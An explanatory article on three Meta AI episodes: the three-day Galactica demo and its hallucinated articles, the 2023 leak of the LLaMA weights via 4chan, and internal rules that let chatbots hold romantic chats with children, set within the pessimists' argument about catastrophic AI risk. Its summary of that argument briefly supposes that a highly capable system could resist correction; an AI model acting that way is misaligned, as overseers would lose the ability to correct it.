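# Meta's AI safety episodes: Galactica, the LLaMA leak and the chatbot rules for minors

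## Why do Meta's AI episodes come up in arguments about catastrophic risk?

Meta Platforms, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a large developer of artificial intelligence (AI). Three of its AI projects went wrong in public between 2022 and 2025. In November 2022, Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientists, within three days of launching it. The following March, someone posted a download link for LLaMA, a set of models that Meta had offered only to approved researchers. The Reuters article *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) then reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

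These episodes come up in arguments about catastrophic risk because of what they may reveal about the people in charge, though none of them threatened a catastrophe. Some researchers and writers believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The pessimists among them think advanced AI will very probably cause human extinction if companies build it under present conditions. They argue in part that developers and governments are too careless or too badly organised to handle dangerous AI safely. They cite Meta's record as some of the evidence for this claim, which is known as the inadequacy argument.

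### The people and teams at Meta

Pessimists about AI pay attention to Meta in particular partly because Yann LeCun, for years its best-known scientist, has publicly dismissed existential risk. LeCun led FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), the company's long-standing research laboratory, and later became its chief AI scientist. He also defended Galactica in public when others attacked it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sets the direction of its AI work.

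Galactica came from the Papers with Code team at Meta AI, the company's AI research organisation. Its purpose was to study whether language models could organise scientific knowledge automatically, according to Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the description of the largest version. LLaMA was also a research release. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, discussed both models with VentureBeat (2023) a year after the Galactica demo, and said that Meta had applied lessons from Galactica to its next generation of models.

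Meta's chatbots come from its product teams, which work on generative AI that produces text and images. They include Meta AI, a general assistant, and AI characters, which are chatbots with a persona that Meta or its users create. The rules that Reuters saw were titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". They set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training such products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* (2025), which carried the Reuters report.

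On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg combined research and products in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put it under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, who joined as part of a $14.3 billion deal between the two firms (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). In a later memo, Wang divided the organisation into four teams. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* describes three of them: TBD Lab, which trains the largest models; FAIR; and a products and applied research group under Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub. The fourth runs technical infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. The change left LeCun reporting to Wang, who was 28 and, as Goldman notes, not a computer scientist. In November 2025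 SiliconANGLE (2025) reported LeCun's departure and noted that Meta had also cut 600 jobs in the new organisation, including those of some senior FAIR directors.

The episodes came from different parts of Meta, under different managers, so any lesson drawn from all of them has to be about the company's leadership and incentives.

### Language models, weights and kinds of release

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the sequence, and predicting again. Developers measure the training text in tokens, which are pieces of words. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gives the size of the training text for the two largest LLaMA models as 1.4 trillion tokens. Galactica was trained on much less text, 106 billion tokens, 83% of it from scientific papers.

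During training, the program repeatedly guesses the next token, compares the guess with the real text, and adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, so that the right token becomes more likely. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and Galactica in five, from 125 million to 120 billion. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and they fit in a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. They can also train it further on material they choose, which is called fine-tuning and can change how the model behaves. When LLaMA's weights leaked, CyberScoop pointed out that the files let people adapt the model to whatever purpose they wished.

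How a company releases a model therefore matters a great deal. With a demo, the company puts up a web page where people type requests but keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can watch the use, change the settings or switch the page off. In a gated release, the company gives the weights to approved applicants, usually on conditions, and depends on each of them to keep the files private. Meta chose this route for LLaMA, allowing only non-commercial research and considering applications case by case from academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government and civil society. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights, whatever the licence. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023 and licensed it for commercial use. People often call such models "open source", but VentureBeat notes that neither LLaMA nor Llama 2 is fully open by the traditional definition, so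 "open-weight" is more accurate.

The practical difference is that Meta could end the Galactica demo at any moment but could not recall a file that strangers had already copied. People easily confuse the forms of release in Galactica's case, because Meta had published the model's weights alongside the demo under a non-commercial licence. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduced the team's notice of 17 November 2022, which paused the demo and told researchers that the models were still available to them. Twelve days later, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) wrote in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the model's code.

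The complaint that ended the demo concerned hallucination, which is fluent output that states false things or cites sources that do not exist. A language model on its own produces likely text from its weights rather than looking facts up in a database. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Galactica*, the paper that introduced the model, that separate pieces of information can blend together in those weights. A reference to a plausible author with a plausible title can be very likely text even when no such paper exists. Meta warned in its description of Galactica that the model was "often prone to hallucination", and that training on good academic sources did not prevent this, especially on little-cited subjects. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released two weeks after the Galactica demo went down, had the same defect, and OpenAI admitted this at launch.

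### The inadequacy argument

The argument takes conduct in small matters as evidence about conduct in a very large one. In steps:

1. Advanced AI may be very dangerous, to the point of causing human extinction.
2. Handling such a danger safely needs great care from the companies that build the systems and from the governments that oversee them.
3. The way developers behave on smaller matters shows how much care they take.
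4. On smaller matters they behave poorly.
5. So developers will not handle the danger safely.

Meta's episodes are relevant only to step 4. They do not support step 1, because a chatbot flirting with a child is a serious wrong but not evidence that a future system could escape human control. A reader who rejects step 1 can accept the other steps and conclude only that Meta is careless with its products.

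The inference depends on step 3, which assumes partly that the same executives, incentives and habits will be at work when the stakes rise, and partly that the smaller problems are easier. Keeping chatbots from romancing children requires no scientific breakthrough, the right rule is obvious, and a failure can be corrected. Pessimists reason that a company that gets this wrong is unlikely to do better on a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve and where the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from. The opposing view is that firms take care in proportion to what they believe is at stake. If so, laxity over a research demo is weak evidence of how the same firm would treat a system it thought could kill people.

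People who are not pessimists reason in a similar way. MIT Technology Review, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, said that Meta's "hubris" over Galactica showed a "blind spot" across the large technology companies. This also draws a conclusion about an industry's character from one episode, but the blind spot concerned how limited language models are, whereas pessimists fear how capable they will become. On the chatbots, The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* credits the two reporters with revealing Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation". "Willingness" is a stronger charge than carelessness, and it matters for step 3 because knowingly accepting a harm is a different fault from failing to notice it.

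The inadequacy argument is one of several premises pessimists rely on. They also hold, broadly, that present training methods give developers no reliable control over the goals a powerful system ends up with, that a system more capable than its makers could resist correction, and that competition pushes companies to go ahead regardless. They use the inadequacy argument to answer the objection that competent people would see the trouble coming and fix it in time. A pessimist who thinks the technical problem is too hard for even a very careful company could drop the argument, and every example from Meta, without changing their forecast.

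Meta comes up in these arguments partly because of what it says it is building. In the June 2025 memo that Goldman obtained, Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight." The term has no agreed definition but usually means intelligence far beyond human ability in virtually every field, which is the kind of system pessimists fear. Meta also has the money to try, and pessimists would worry much less about a small firm with the same record. Goldman put Meta's advertising revenue at more than $40 billion a quarter and its spending on data centres in the tens of billions.

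### Main events, November 2022 to October 2026

Most of the 2026 court cases are about how social media is designed and how it affects young people, and only partly about AI. The clearest exception is the August ruling in New Mexico, where the judge ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots (Reuters, *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*). Sources differ on the total for Meta's settlement with the states that same month. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) gives up to $17 billion, and The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) gives up to $18 billion.

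- 15 November 2022: Meta launches Galactica with a public demo.
- 17 November 2022: The Papers with Code team pauses the demo.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 24 February 2023: Meta announces LLaMA and invites researchers to apply for the weights.
- Early March 2023: Someone posts a download link for the LLaMA weights to 4chan, an anonymous message board.
- July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2 for commercial use.
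- 30 June 2025: Zuckerberg creates Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- 14 August 2025: Reuters reports on the chatbot standards; Meta confirms that the document is genuine and says it has removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children.
- Later in August 2025: Meta announces "interim changes" that limit teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity, as The Decoder (2025) reported.
- November 2025: News outlets report LeCun's departure from Meta.
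- March 2026: A New Mexico jury orders Meta to pay $375 million over the safety of its platforms for children, and a Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's case.
- 6 August 2026: Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico orders Meta to pay a further $567 million and to restrict its chatbots' dealings with children.
- 26 August 2026: Meta and the states that sued it announce their settlement of the federal child-safety case.
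- 30 October 2026: Lawyers for an 18-year-old plaintiff announce a settlement with Meta, two days after jury selection began in a second Los Angeles trial.

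## What was Galactica, and why was its demo withdrawn after three days?

Galactica was a language model that Meta offered to scientists as a new way to find, summarise and combine research. Its lead author, Ross Taylor, had joined Meta through Papers with Code, a London startup Meta bought in 2019 (*Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor, 2026, the write-up of a talk he gave with Chengxi Taylor). His team wanted to ease what it called information overload. In May 2022 researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to a single preprint server. Search engines could only point readers to them, and people still had to read the papers and write the review articles and encyclopedia entries. Taylor and colleagues proposed that a language model could store the literature in its weights and write those summaries on request.

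### Training text and special markers

Most language models of the time learned from text scraped from the web with little selection. Taylor and colleagues wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection could do as well. They gathered 48 million papers and added textbooks, encyclopedias, scientific computer code, and databases of chemicals and proteins. For about 40 million of the papers they had only the abstract, because the full text was not open access. They also left out papers from journals with a low impact factor, a measure of how often a journal is cited. Since the collection was small, they ran it through the model a little more than four times, stopping when the largest version began to overfit, which means fitting the training texts at the expense of new ones. That version has 120 billion weights, and the team went no larger so that a single server could run it.

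The team also put markers at the start and end of each citation in the training text, with the title and first author of the cited work in between. From such text a model learns what kind of title tends to follow a given sentence. A user could then type a sentence, add the opening marker, and get a suggested reference. The team also tried identifying each cited paper by a code. Titles produced more accurate predictions, but they made the smaller models more likely to make up a reference. The team chose titles and noted the trade-off.

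A second pair of markers enclosed step-by-step working. Language models are bad at multi-step calculations when they have to answer at once, and published solutions often skip steps the author did in their head. So the team prepared about 21,500 problems with the working written out between the markers. When a prompt ended with the opening marker, the model wrote its working before its answer. It could also write a short program to do the arithmetic, though the team did not run these programs in its tests.

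### How well it did in 2022

The scores below compare models as of November 2022, and later models surpassed them long ago. They help explain why the team could believe Galactica was worth launching. GPT-3 came from OpenAI, PaLM and Minerva from Google, Chinchilla from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, OPT from Meta itself, and BLOOM from an international group of researchers.

| Test | Largest Galactica | Other models |
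|---|---|---|
| Writing out 434 well-known equations, given their names | 68.2% | GPT-3 49.0%, BLOOM 21.4%, OPT 8.9% |
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 20.4% | PaLM 8.8%, Minerva 33.6% |
| Mathematics questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions | 41.3% | Chinchilla 35.7% |
| College biology questions from MMLU | 68.8% | Chinchilla 79.9% |
| PubMedQA, questions about medical research | 77.6% | previous best 72.2% |

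Some of these results need qualifying. The team had included PubMedQA's training questions in Galactica's training text. On MATH, Galactica beat PaLM, which had more than four times as many weights, but lost to Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical writing. The markers for step-by-step working raised Galactica's score on the MMLU mathematics questions from 35.8% to 41.3%, but on MATH they did less well than the usual method of showing the model a few worked examples first. Chinchilla also beat Galactica on most school-level science, which Taylor and colleagues put down to Galactica's training text being largely research papers.

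The team tested citations in three ways. Given the name of a machine-learning method or dataset, the largest model identified the paper that introduced it 51.9% of the time. For concepts from other fields the figure was 69.1%, on only 110 examples. In the third test, which came closest to what a working scientist would want, the team cut off a passage from a paper just before a reference and checked whether the model could supply the reference the author had given. It did so in 36.6% of 1,869 cases. Search software did worse on all three tests and reached at most 8.2% on the third. The team concluded that language models might one day replace search as a way to find papers.

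The accuracy scores in that comparison count all mistakes alike, which hides a difference that matters to users. Search software picks from an index of real papers, so even its wrong answers are real papers, whereas Galactica composes a title and may cite a paper that nobody wrote. The model also favoured frequently cited papers. Taylor and colleagues wrote that it probably needed additions before anyone used it in a finished product.

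The Galactica team also published a discouraging result on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects that measures how often a model gives true answers. Galactica scored 26%, against 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM. The team called this low in absolute terms. Because it had chosen its training text carefully, it inferred that bad data could not be the only reason language models do poorly on such questions.

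### How a false premise becomes a convincing article

The protein tests hint at how the model arrived at its answers. The team removed all the proteins of elephants and their relatives from the training text, then asked the model to describe them from their chemical sequences alone. A mid-sized version gave every descriptive keyword correctly for one elephant protein, but the training text contained a horse protein whose sequence was 91.8% the same. On proteins with fewer close relatives in the training text, the keyword score stopped improving as the model grew. Taylor and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a rough measure of similarity and was applying the descriptions of known proteins to similar ones.

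This kind of matching works when the subject exists and has well-documented relatives. Users of the demo soon found that it also produces an answer when the subject does not exist. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) cites one example that users published, an encyclopedia-style article about bears living in space.

To see how a model gets there, start with what training rewards. A language model gives a text a probability by multiplying the probability of each token, given the tokens before it:

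P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁ is the first token, and P(t₂ | t₁) is the probability that t₂ follows it. Training raises this probability for the real texts in the collection. The formula doesn't measure truth, so true sentences score well only to the extent that the collection contains them or sentences like them. Andrew Ng (2022), a machine-learning researcher and teacher, made the same point in his newsletter. He wrote in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that a model that makes up facts can still score well on this objective.

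Suppose someone asks for an encyclopedia article on bears in space. The model continues the request as if it were the beginning of a document. In the training text, an encyclopedia heading almost always comes before an article that treats its subject as real, because people seldom write encyclopedia entries on things that never happened. The model is therefore more likely to open with a neutral definition of the subject than with a statement that no bear lives in space.

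The opening sentence then becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. Articles about space missions contain names and dates, and articles about bears contain species and habitats, so the model supplies both. Each invented detail makes further details of the same kind more probable, since a coherent article does not contradict itself. Where a real article would cite a source, the model is likely to produce a citation marker, followed by a plausible title and author. The result is both fluent and false because the model has reproduced the form of a reliable article without any constraint from the facts.

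Galactica was also a base model, meaning it had been through only this kind of training. Developers usually then train a model on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This second stage teaches it to respond to a request, and sometimes to question it, where a base model would only continue the text. The team had mixed some questions and answers into Galactica's training text but left this second stage to future work. A year later, Ross Taylor conceded in a post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied on his blog, that the team had released a "demo of a base model without checks".

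### What Meta promised and what it warned

On launch day, the Papers with Code Twitter account announced that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve mathematics problems, write encyclopedia articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues record that the demo's website called the model a new interface to "what we know about the universe". LeCun went further in a post quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022), telling readers that they could type a text and Galactica would generate "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

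The same website also listed the model's limitations. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues counted three: the model could hallucinate, its quality depended on how often a subject came up in the literature, and it could sound highly confident. Taylor remembered four disclaimers. His team had written in the paper that people need assurance that a model's output is correct, and that building a way to check it was critical before anyone used language models in real products, but the demo had no such check.

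Anyone who read only LeCun's post would have expected Galactica to write papers with dependable references, but in the paper's most realistic test the model gave the reference the original author had cited little more than a third of the time. Meta was not hiding this defect, since the team put warnings where visitors could find them. But the warnings were on a web page and near the end of a long technical paper, while the announcement was widely shared. The paper also encouraged high expectations by mentioning that the team had used Galactica to help write it, including to suggest missing citations.

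### From Tuesday to Thursday

Meta launched Galactica on Tuesday 15 November 2022. The announcement drew more than 7,000 likes, according to Chartier-Edwards and colleagues, and LeCun, Pineau and researchers at rival companies shared it. People immediately began trying the demo and posting its worst results.

On Thursday 17 November the Papers with Code team announced that it had "paused the demo for now". Ng counted two days from launch to withdrawal, while MIT Technology Review's headline gave three, and most later accounts have followed the headline. Both counts fit the dates, since the demo launched on the 15th and was online on three calendar dates. When journalists asked Meta for an explanation, the company referred them to the Papers with Code post, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. That post thanked users for their feedback but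 gave no reason for the withdrawal. A year later, Pineau told VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Meta had acted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it".

The demo had still not returned a year later, so the pause became permanent in practice. The weights stayed public, and Chartier-Edwards and colleagues note that people were still downloading them thousands of times several months after the release. Pineau said in 2023 that she still got many requests for the model. Withdrawing the demo therefore protected casual visitors but did not stop anyone from faking papers with a downloaded copy.

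LeCun wrote that the demo was offline for now and added, "It’s no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" His complaint blamed the false articles on people who had set out to get them. That was true of the bears, but users also found faults when they used the demo as Meta had intended. Silicon Republic reported that Enric Domingo, a machine-learning engineer, at first called Galactica a very interesting tool for exploring new topics and praised it for giving its sources. After more testing, he found that it gave references only when it wrote an encyclopedia article, and he suspected that those references were inaccurate or incomplete.

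### The case against the demo and the case for it

Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, gave the most detailed criticism. He argued that Galactica's text was grammatical and felt real, so it would find its way into scientific submissions, where it would be wrong or biased in ways that are hard to detect and would influence how people think. His concern extended beyond users, who might know that a machine wrote a passage, to reviewers and later readers, who would not.

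LeCun replied that people had long worried about the misuse of language models and that this misuse had largely not happened. Past experience with general-purpose models is limited evidence about a tool that formats its output as a scientific paper. But Black was also making a prediction, and two days of use was too short a time to show who was right.

Other critics objected to the subjects the demo refused to discuss. A request about racism or AIDS returned a message that the query had not passed the content filters and a reminder that this was a scientific language model. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues report that it also refused queer theory and critical race theory. They read the filter as a judgement about which subjects count as science, although its purpose may have been to keep the model from writing something offensive about the groups concerned. Either way, it shut out researchers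 on AIDS, a disease with a very large scientific literature. The team had prepared for one kind of embarrassment, but the filter screened only the subject of a request and did not check whether the answer was true.

MIT Technology Review compared the episode with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and shut down 16 hours later, after users taught it to produce racist and homophobic posts. The magazine considered Galactica less of a disaster but saw the same naivety in both launches. It also quoted Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington. Shah predicted that big technology companies would keep doing this "because they can", and because each fears that a competitor will if it doesn't. His second reason resembles the pessimists' argument about competition, though he was talking about search and access to information.

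In his letter, Ng supported the researchers, found their work impressive and asked people to stop abusing them. He also saw a risk of large-scale fakery and wished that Meta had assessed the model more thoroughly before opening the demo. He suggested limited-access trials instead, in which outsiders could check whether the product was useful and the developer could work on the harms and document its reasoning. He praised the team for withdrawing the demo quickly.

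Ng also attributed the reaction partly to many people's distrust of Meta, whose focus on keeping users engaged had contributed to social polarisation and the spread of disinformation. He contrasted the outcry with the mild treatment of Stability AI, a much smaller company that had released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with few safeguards. He did not think the difference was necessarily unfair, because a company's record matters and large companies can push a new product on far more people.

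### Overclaiming, weak testing or a bad reception?

Chartier-Edwards and colleagues made the fullest attempt so far to explain the failure. They analysed public documents, including the paper, the announcements and later statements by Taylor and Pineau, but did not test the model. They attribute the withdrawal to the gaps between what the model was, how Meta promoted it, and what people did with it. They support this by comparing Galactica with two earlier Meta models, OPT, released in May 2022, and BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot released that August. Meta documented both in more detail and made more modest claims for them. Journalists got BlenderBot 3 to repeat antisemitic stereotypes and deny election results, yet its release did not collapse as Galactica's did.

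The comparison suggests that Meta overclaimed, though it covers only three releases. It also suggests that Meta could have foreseen the trouble, because three months before Galactica the company had watched reporters do what they and other users later did to Galactica.

Pineau's account is hard to reconcile with the launch. She told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project", that Meta had released it in a low-key way, and that people had then come to expect a product that would write their papers for them. But Meta's chief AI scientist had encouraged that expectation on the first day, in almost those words. Pineau was more convincing when she said that hallucination surprised people in 2022 in a way that it no longer did a year later. She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. The TruthfulQA scores give this some support, but the differences are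 small and the test does not cover invented references.

Taylor conceded the main point about testing. He wrote that his team of eight was far smaller than those other companies put on such models, and that they were overstretched and "lost situational awareness" at launch. They had known what the criticisms might be, and had hoped the demo would show them what scientists ask of a language model, to help with later training. Instead, he said, journalists tested the model outside its intended subjects. That defence applies to the bears but not to Domingo's complaint about references, which were central to the model's purpose.

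The team had tested the model a good deal, measuring its accuracy on dozens of benchmarks and publishing the weak results with the strong ones. But according to Taylor, it had not put checks on the demo before the public used it. This was a failure of release management, and it would probably have been easy to avoid, for instance by opening the demo first to a few hundred scientists, as Ng proposed.

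Chartier-Edwards and colleagues suggest that Meta's organisation was partly to blame. Meta had frozen hiring in May 2022 and soon afterwards broke up its central AI structure, moving its Responsible AI team into another group. According to later press reports, this team had shrunk by almost half between 2021 and 2022. A shortage of staff responsible for anticipating problems would fit what happened, but the link to Galactica is conjecture, and in his post Taylor mentions only his own team's workload.

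The third explanation, that the public was unfair, became more plausible after ChatGPT succeeded with the same defect, reaching an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI and Meta had both warned of the defect at launch, so the warnings alone cannot account for the difference. Differences between the products probably explain part of it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to hold a conversation and did not promote it as a writer of scientific papers, so its false answers contradicted less of what the company had claimed. Ng had predicted, before ChatGPT existed, that a company people trusted more would get more leeway. OpenAI's reception fits his prediction but does not prove it, because the two products differed in so many ways.

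The hostility explains why Meta withdrew the demo so fast, and it may have been out of proportion to a fault that every language model shared, but it does not explain the fault. Overclaiming looks like the main cause, because without the promise of finished papers, the article about bears in space would have been a joke about an experimental program. The lack of checks made it easy for users to show within hours that the claim was false. Meta's knowledge of the defect is important evidence for the inadequacy argument. Its researchers had measured and documented the defect, yet the company opened the demo to everyone and let its chief scientist advertise the ability that the measurements called into question. However, Meta corrected the mistake in two days.

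Pineau said that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations and had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models. Taylor wrote that the team should have known better. He stayed to lead work on language models at Meta AI, according to Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. LeCun, however, kept blaming the critics. When Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, someone asked him why researchers had to fill in a form to get it. He answered that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face" and said that it would destroy the fabric of society.

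## How did the first LLaMA weights leak, and what could Meta do about it?

The form LeCun was defending was an online application for the LLaMA weights, and little else kept them from the public. Meta announced the four models on 24 February 2023 and sent a download link to each applicant it approved. About a week later, someone posted the files on 4chan.

### Why Meta shared the models, and why it restricted them

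Meta said in its announcement that few researchers could afford to train or run a large language model. This made it harder for them to learn how such models work and to reduce their bias, toxicity and false statements. Giving researchers the weights would help, because people who can only send requests to a company's server cannot inspect or retrain the model.

Meta said it restricted access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but did not describe the misuse it had in mind. LeCun's remark about the vitriol over Galactica suggests that Meta also wanted to avoid a second public embarrassment. The restrictions were partly a habit, since a spokesperson told reporters after the leak that Meta had shared earlier language models in a similar way.

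### A small model that was as good as a large one

Researchers at the time usually asked how to get the best model from a given training budget. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, focused more on the cost of running a model after training. Meta therefore trained small models on far more text than usual, which made training more expensive but the finished models cheaper to use. An influential guideline recommended 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights, but Meta's 7-billion-weight model was still improving after a trillion.

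The LLaMA paper's main result was that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. The scores below are percentages of correct answers from early 2023, and later models have surpassed all of them.

| Test | LLaMA, 13 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | LLaMA, 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 78.1 | 60.5 | 85.3 |
| ARC, harder school science questions | 52.7 | 51.4 | 56.0 |
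| RACE, reading tests for high-school pupils | 47.2 | 45.5 | 51.6 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 46.9 | 43.9 | 63.4 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 80.1 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 56.4 | 57.6 | 60.2 |

Most of the smaller model's leads over GPT-3 were narrow, and GPT-3 was already almost three years old. On MMLU, the largest LLaMA trailed the best models from Google and DeepMind by a few points, and a version trained further to follow instructions scored 68.9%, against 77.4% for a newer OpenAI model. But the companies had not released those models' weights, so LLaMA was the most powerful language model that the public could download, as CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

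The model's small size determined who could run it. The files for all four versions came to 235 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. At that rate GPT-3 would need 350 gigabytes of memory, while the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA needs about 26. Touvron and colleagues could run that version on a single data-centre graphics processor. Users soon reduced the memory needed by rounding each weight to one byte. Within days of the leak, one user reported running the 65-billion-weight version on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour.

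Meta designed LLaMA to run on cheaper machines so that researchers without much money could use it. This also made the model more worth stealing for people Meta had not approved, since more of them could afford to run it.

### From 4chan to the takedown notices

A user called "llamanon" posted a torrent link to the weights in a 4chan thread about role-playing with chatbots, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Torrents let people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. The magazine dated the post to Thursday evening in India, 2 March. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) gave 3 March, the date most accounts use.

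Someone then proposed a change to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The proposal, a public "pull request" of the kind anyone can submit, suggested adding the torrent link to Meta's instructions to "save bandwidth". It included Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process. A second pull request offered another set of weights.

Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who uses the name shawwn on GitHub, then noticed that the torrent included a download script containing the personal link Meta had sent the leaker. The link still worked and was much faster than the torrent, so around 4 March he published a script that used it. Meta shut off the link a couple of hours later, but Presser already had the files. He put copies on another storage service and changed his script to fetch them from there. Downloading all four models took him 98 minutes,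 while training the largest had taken about 21 days on 2,048 processors.

Meta did not deny the leak. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

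Meanwhile Meta had begun asking websites to remove copies. By the week of 6 March it had complained to Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models, about a user's LLaMA page. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, passed on Meta's claim of copyright infringement and asked both sides to respond publicly if they could. Vice attributed this notice to GitHub, but the wording matches the Hugging Face notice. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also warned users not to upload the weights.

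The GitHub notice came on 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak. Meta (2023), through a contractor called OpSec Online, demanded the removal of Presser's project and claimed that most of the copies other users had made also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 projects in the network. But Presser had published a script for fetching the weights, so removing it did not affect the torrent or the copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

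Meta's reliance on copyright was also awkward. Lawyers could argue that weights are the output of a mathematical process, not a work that someone wrote, and Meta had trained LLaMA on a large collection of other people's writing. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* later passed on a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright to protect its model while arguing against applying the law to everyone else.

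### A recipient's breach, not a break-in

Presser's discovery is the best evidence of how the files got out. Meta had issued the link to someone, so the leak most likely came from a person Meta had approved, or from someone that person had given the link to. None of the reports describes an intrusion into Meta's computers, and Meta's statement referred only to the approval process.

A company can guard against break-ins by securing its servers and monitoring its staff's accounts. To stop approved recipients from sharing the weights against the rules, it can only choose recipients more carefully, give them less, or keep the weights and let researchers work on its machines. The leak is therefore weak evidence of whether Meta could protect a model it meant to keep secret, and better evidence of how it judged the risk of giving files to outsiders.

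Meta does seem to have been slow to disable the download link. It kept working for about a day after the leaker published it inside the torrent, and it worked for people other than its intended user. Meta could have limited each link to one download, or watched for links that many people were using. The torrent was already circulating by then, so a faster response would probably have made little difference, but these precautions are easy to take.

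Some people suspected that Meta didn't mind the leak. A commenter under Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noted that the pull request with the torrent link had been open on Meta's page for days, and asked whether the leak was a publicity stunt. Meta could easily have closed the request. But it also shut off the personal link within hours of Presser's announcement and sent takedown notices, which a company happy with the leak would have had no need to do. It is at least as likely that Meta left the pull request open through neglect.

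### Why Meta could not get the weights back

The torrent made the copies especially hard to remove, because everyone who had finished downloading the files could share them with others. Even if Meta had stopped most of these people, one remaining copy would have been enough to restart the sharing. Meta's takedown notices could make the weights harder to find on well-known websites and discourage businesses from using them openly, but they could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

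Prevention was difficult too, because the files were only as safe as the least careful recipient. Suppose that Meta approves *n* people and that each of them, independently, has a probability *p* of leaking the files. The probability that at least one of them does so is

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Vetting that works well for each applicant can still fail for the group. If one recipient in a thousand would leak the weights, for example, the chance of a leak is 63% after a release to a thousand people and 95% after a release to three thousand. These numbers are only illustrations, since Meta did not say how many people it had approved.

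It is also hard to identify a leaker when everyone holds the same files. Analytics India Magazine described a unique code that could have exposed the leaker, and took the torrent's availability days later as a sign that Meta had done nothing, but Meta had no way to switch off a torrent. The code that Presser found was in the download link, not in the weights, so a more careful leaker could have deleted the script and left no such trace. Meta could have watermarked the weights by making tiny changes to each recipient's copy. That would have helped it find the leaker and might have deterred some people, but it would not have undone the leak.

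### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), which was holding hearings on AI. They praised open models for letting outsiders find flaws and for keeping a few large companies from dominating the field, and did not object to such models in general.

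They wrote that the full model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta "should have known" it would spread, given how little protection the release had. They also accused the company of apparently failing to meaningfully assess the risk beforehand. They compared its sparse documentation with the longer reports OpenAI had published on its closed models, and they worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

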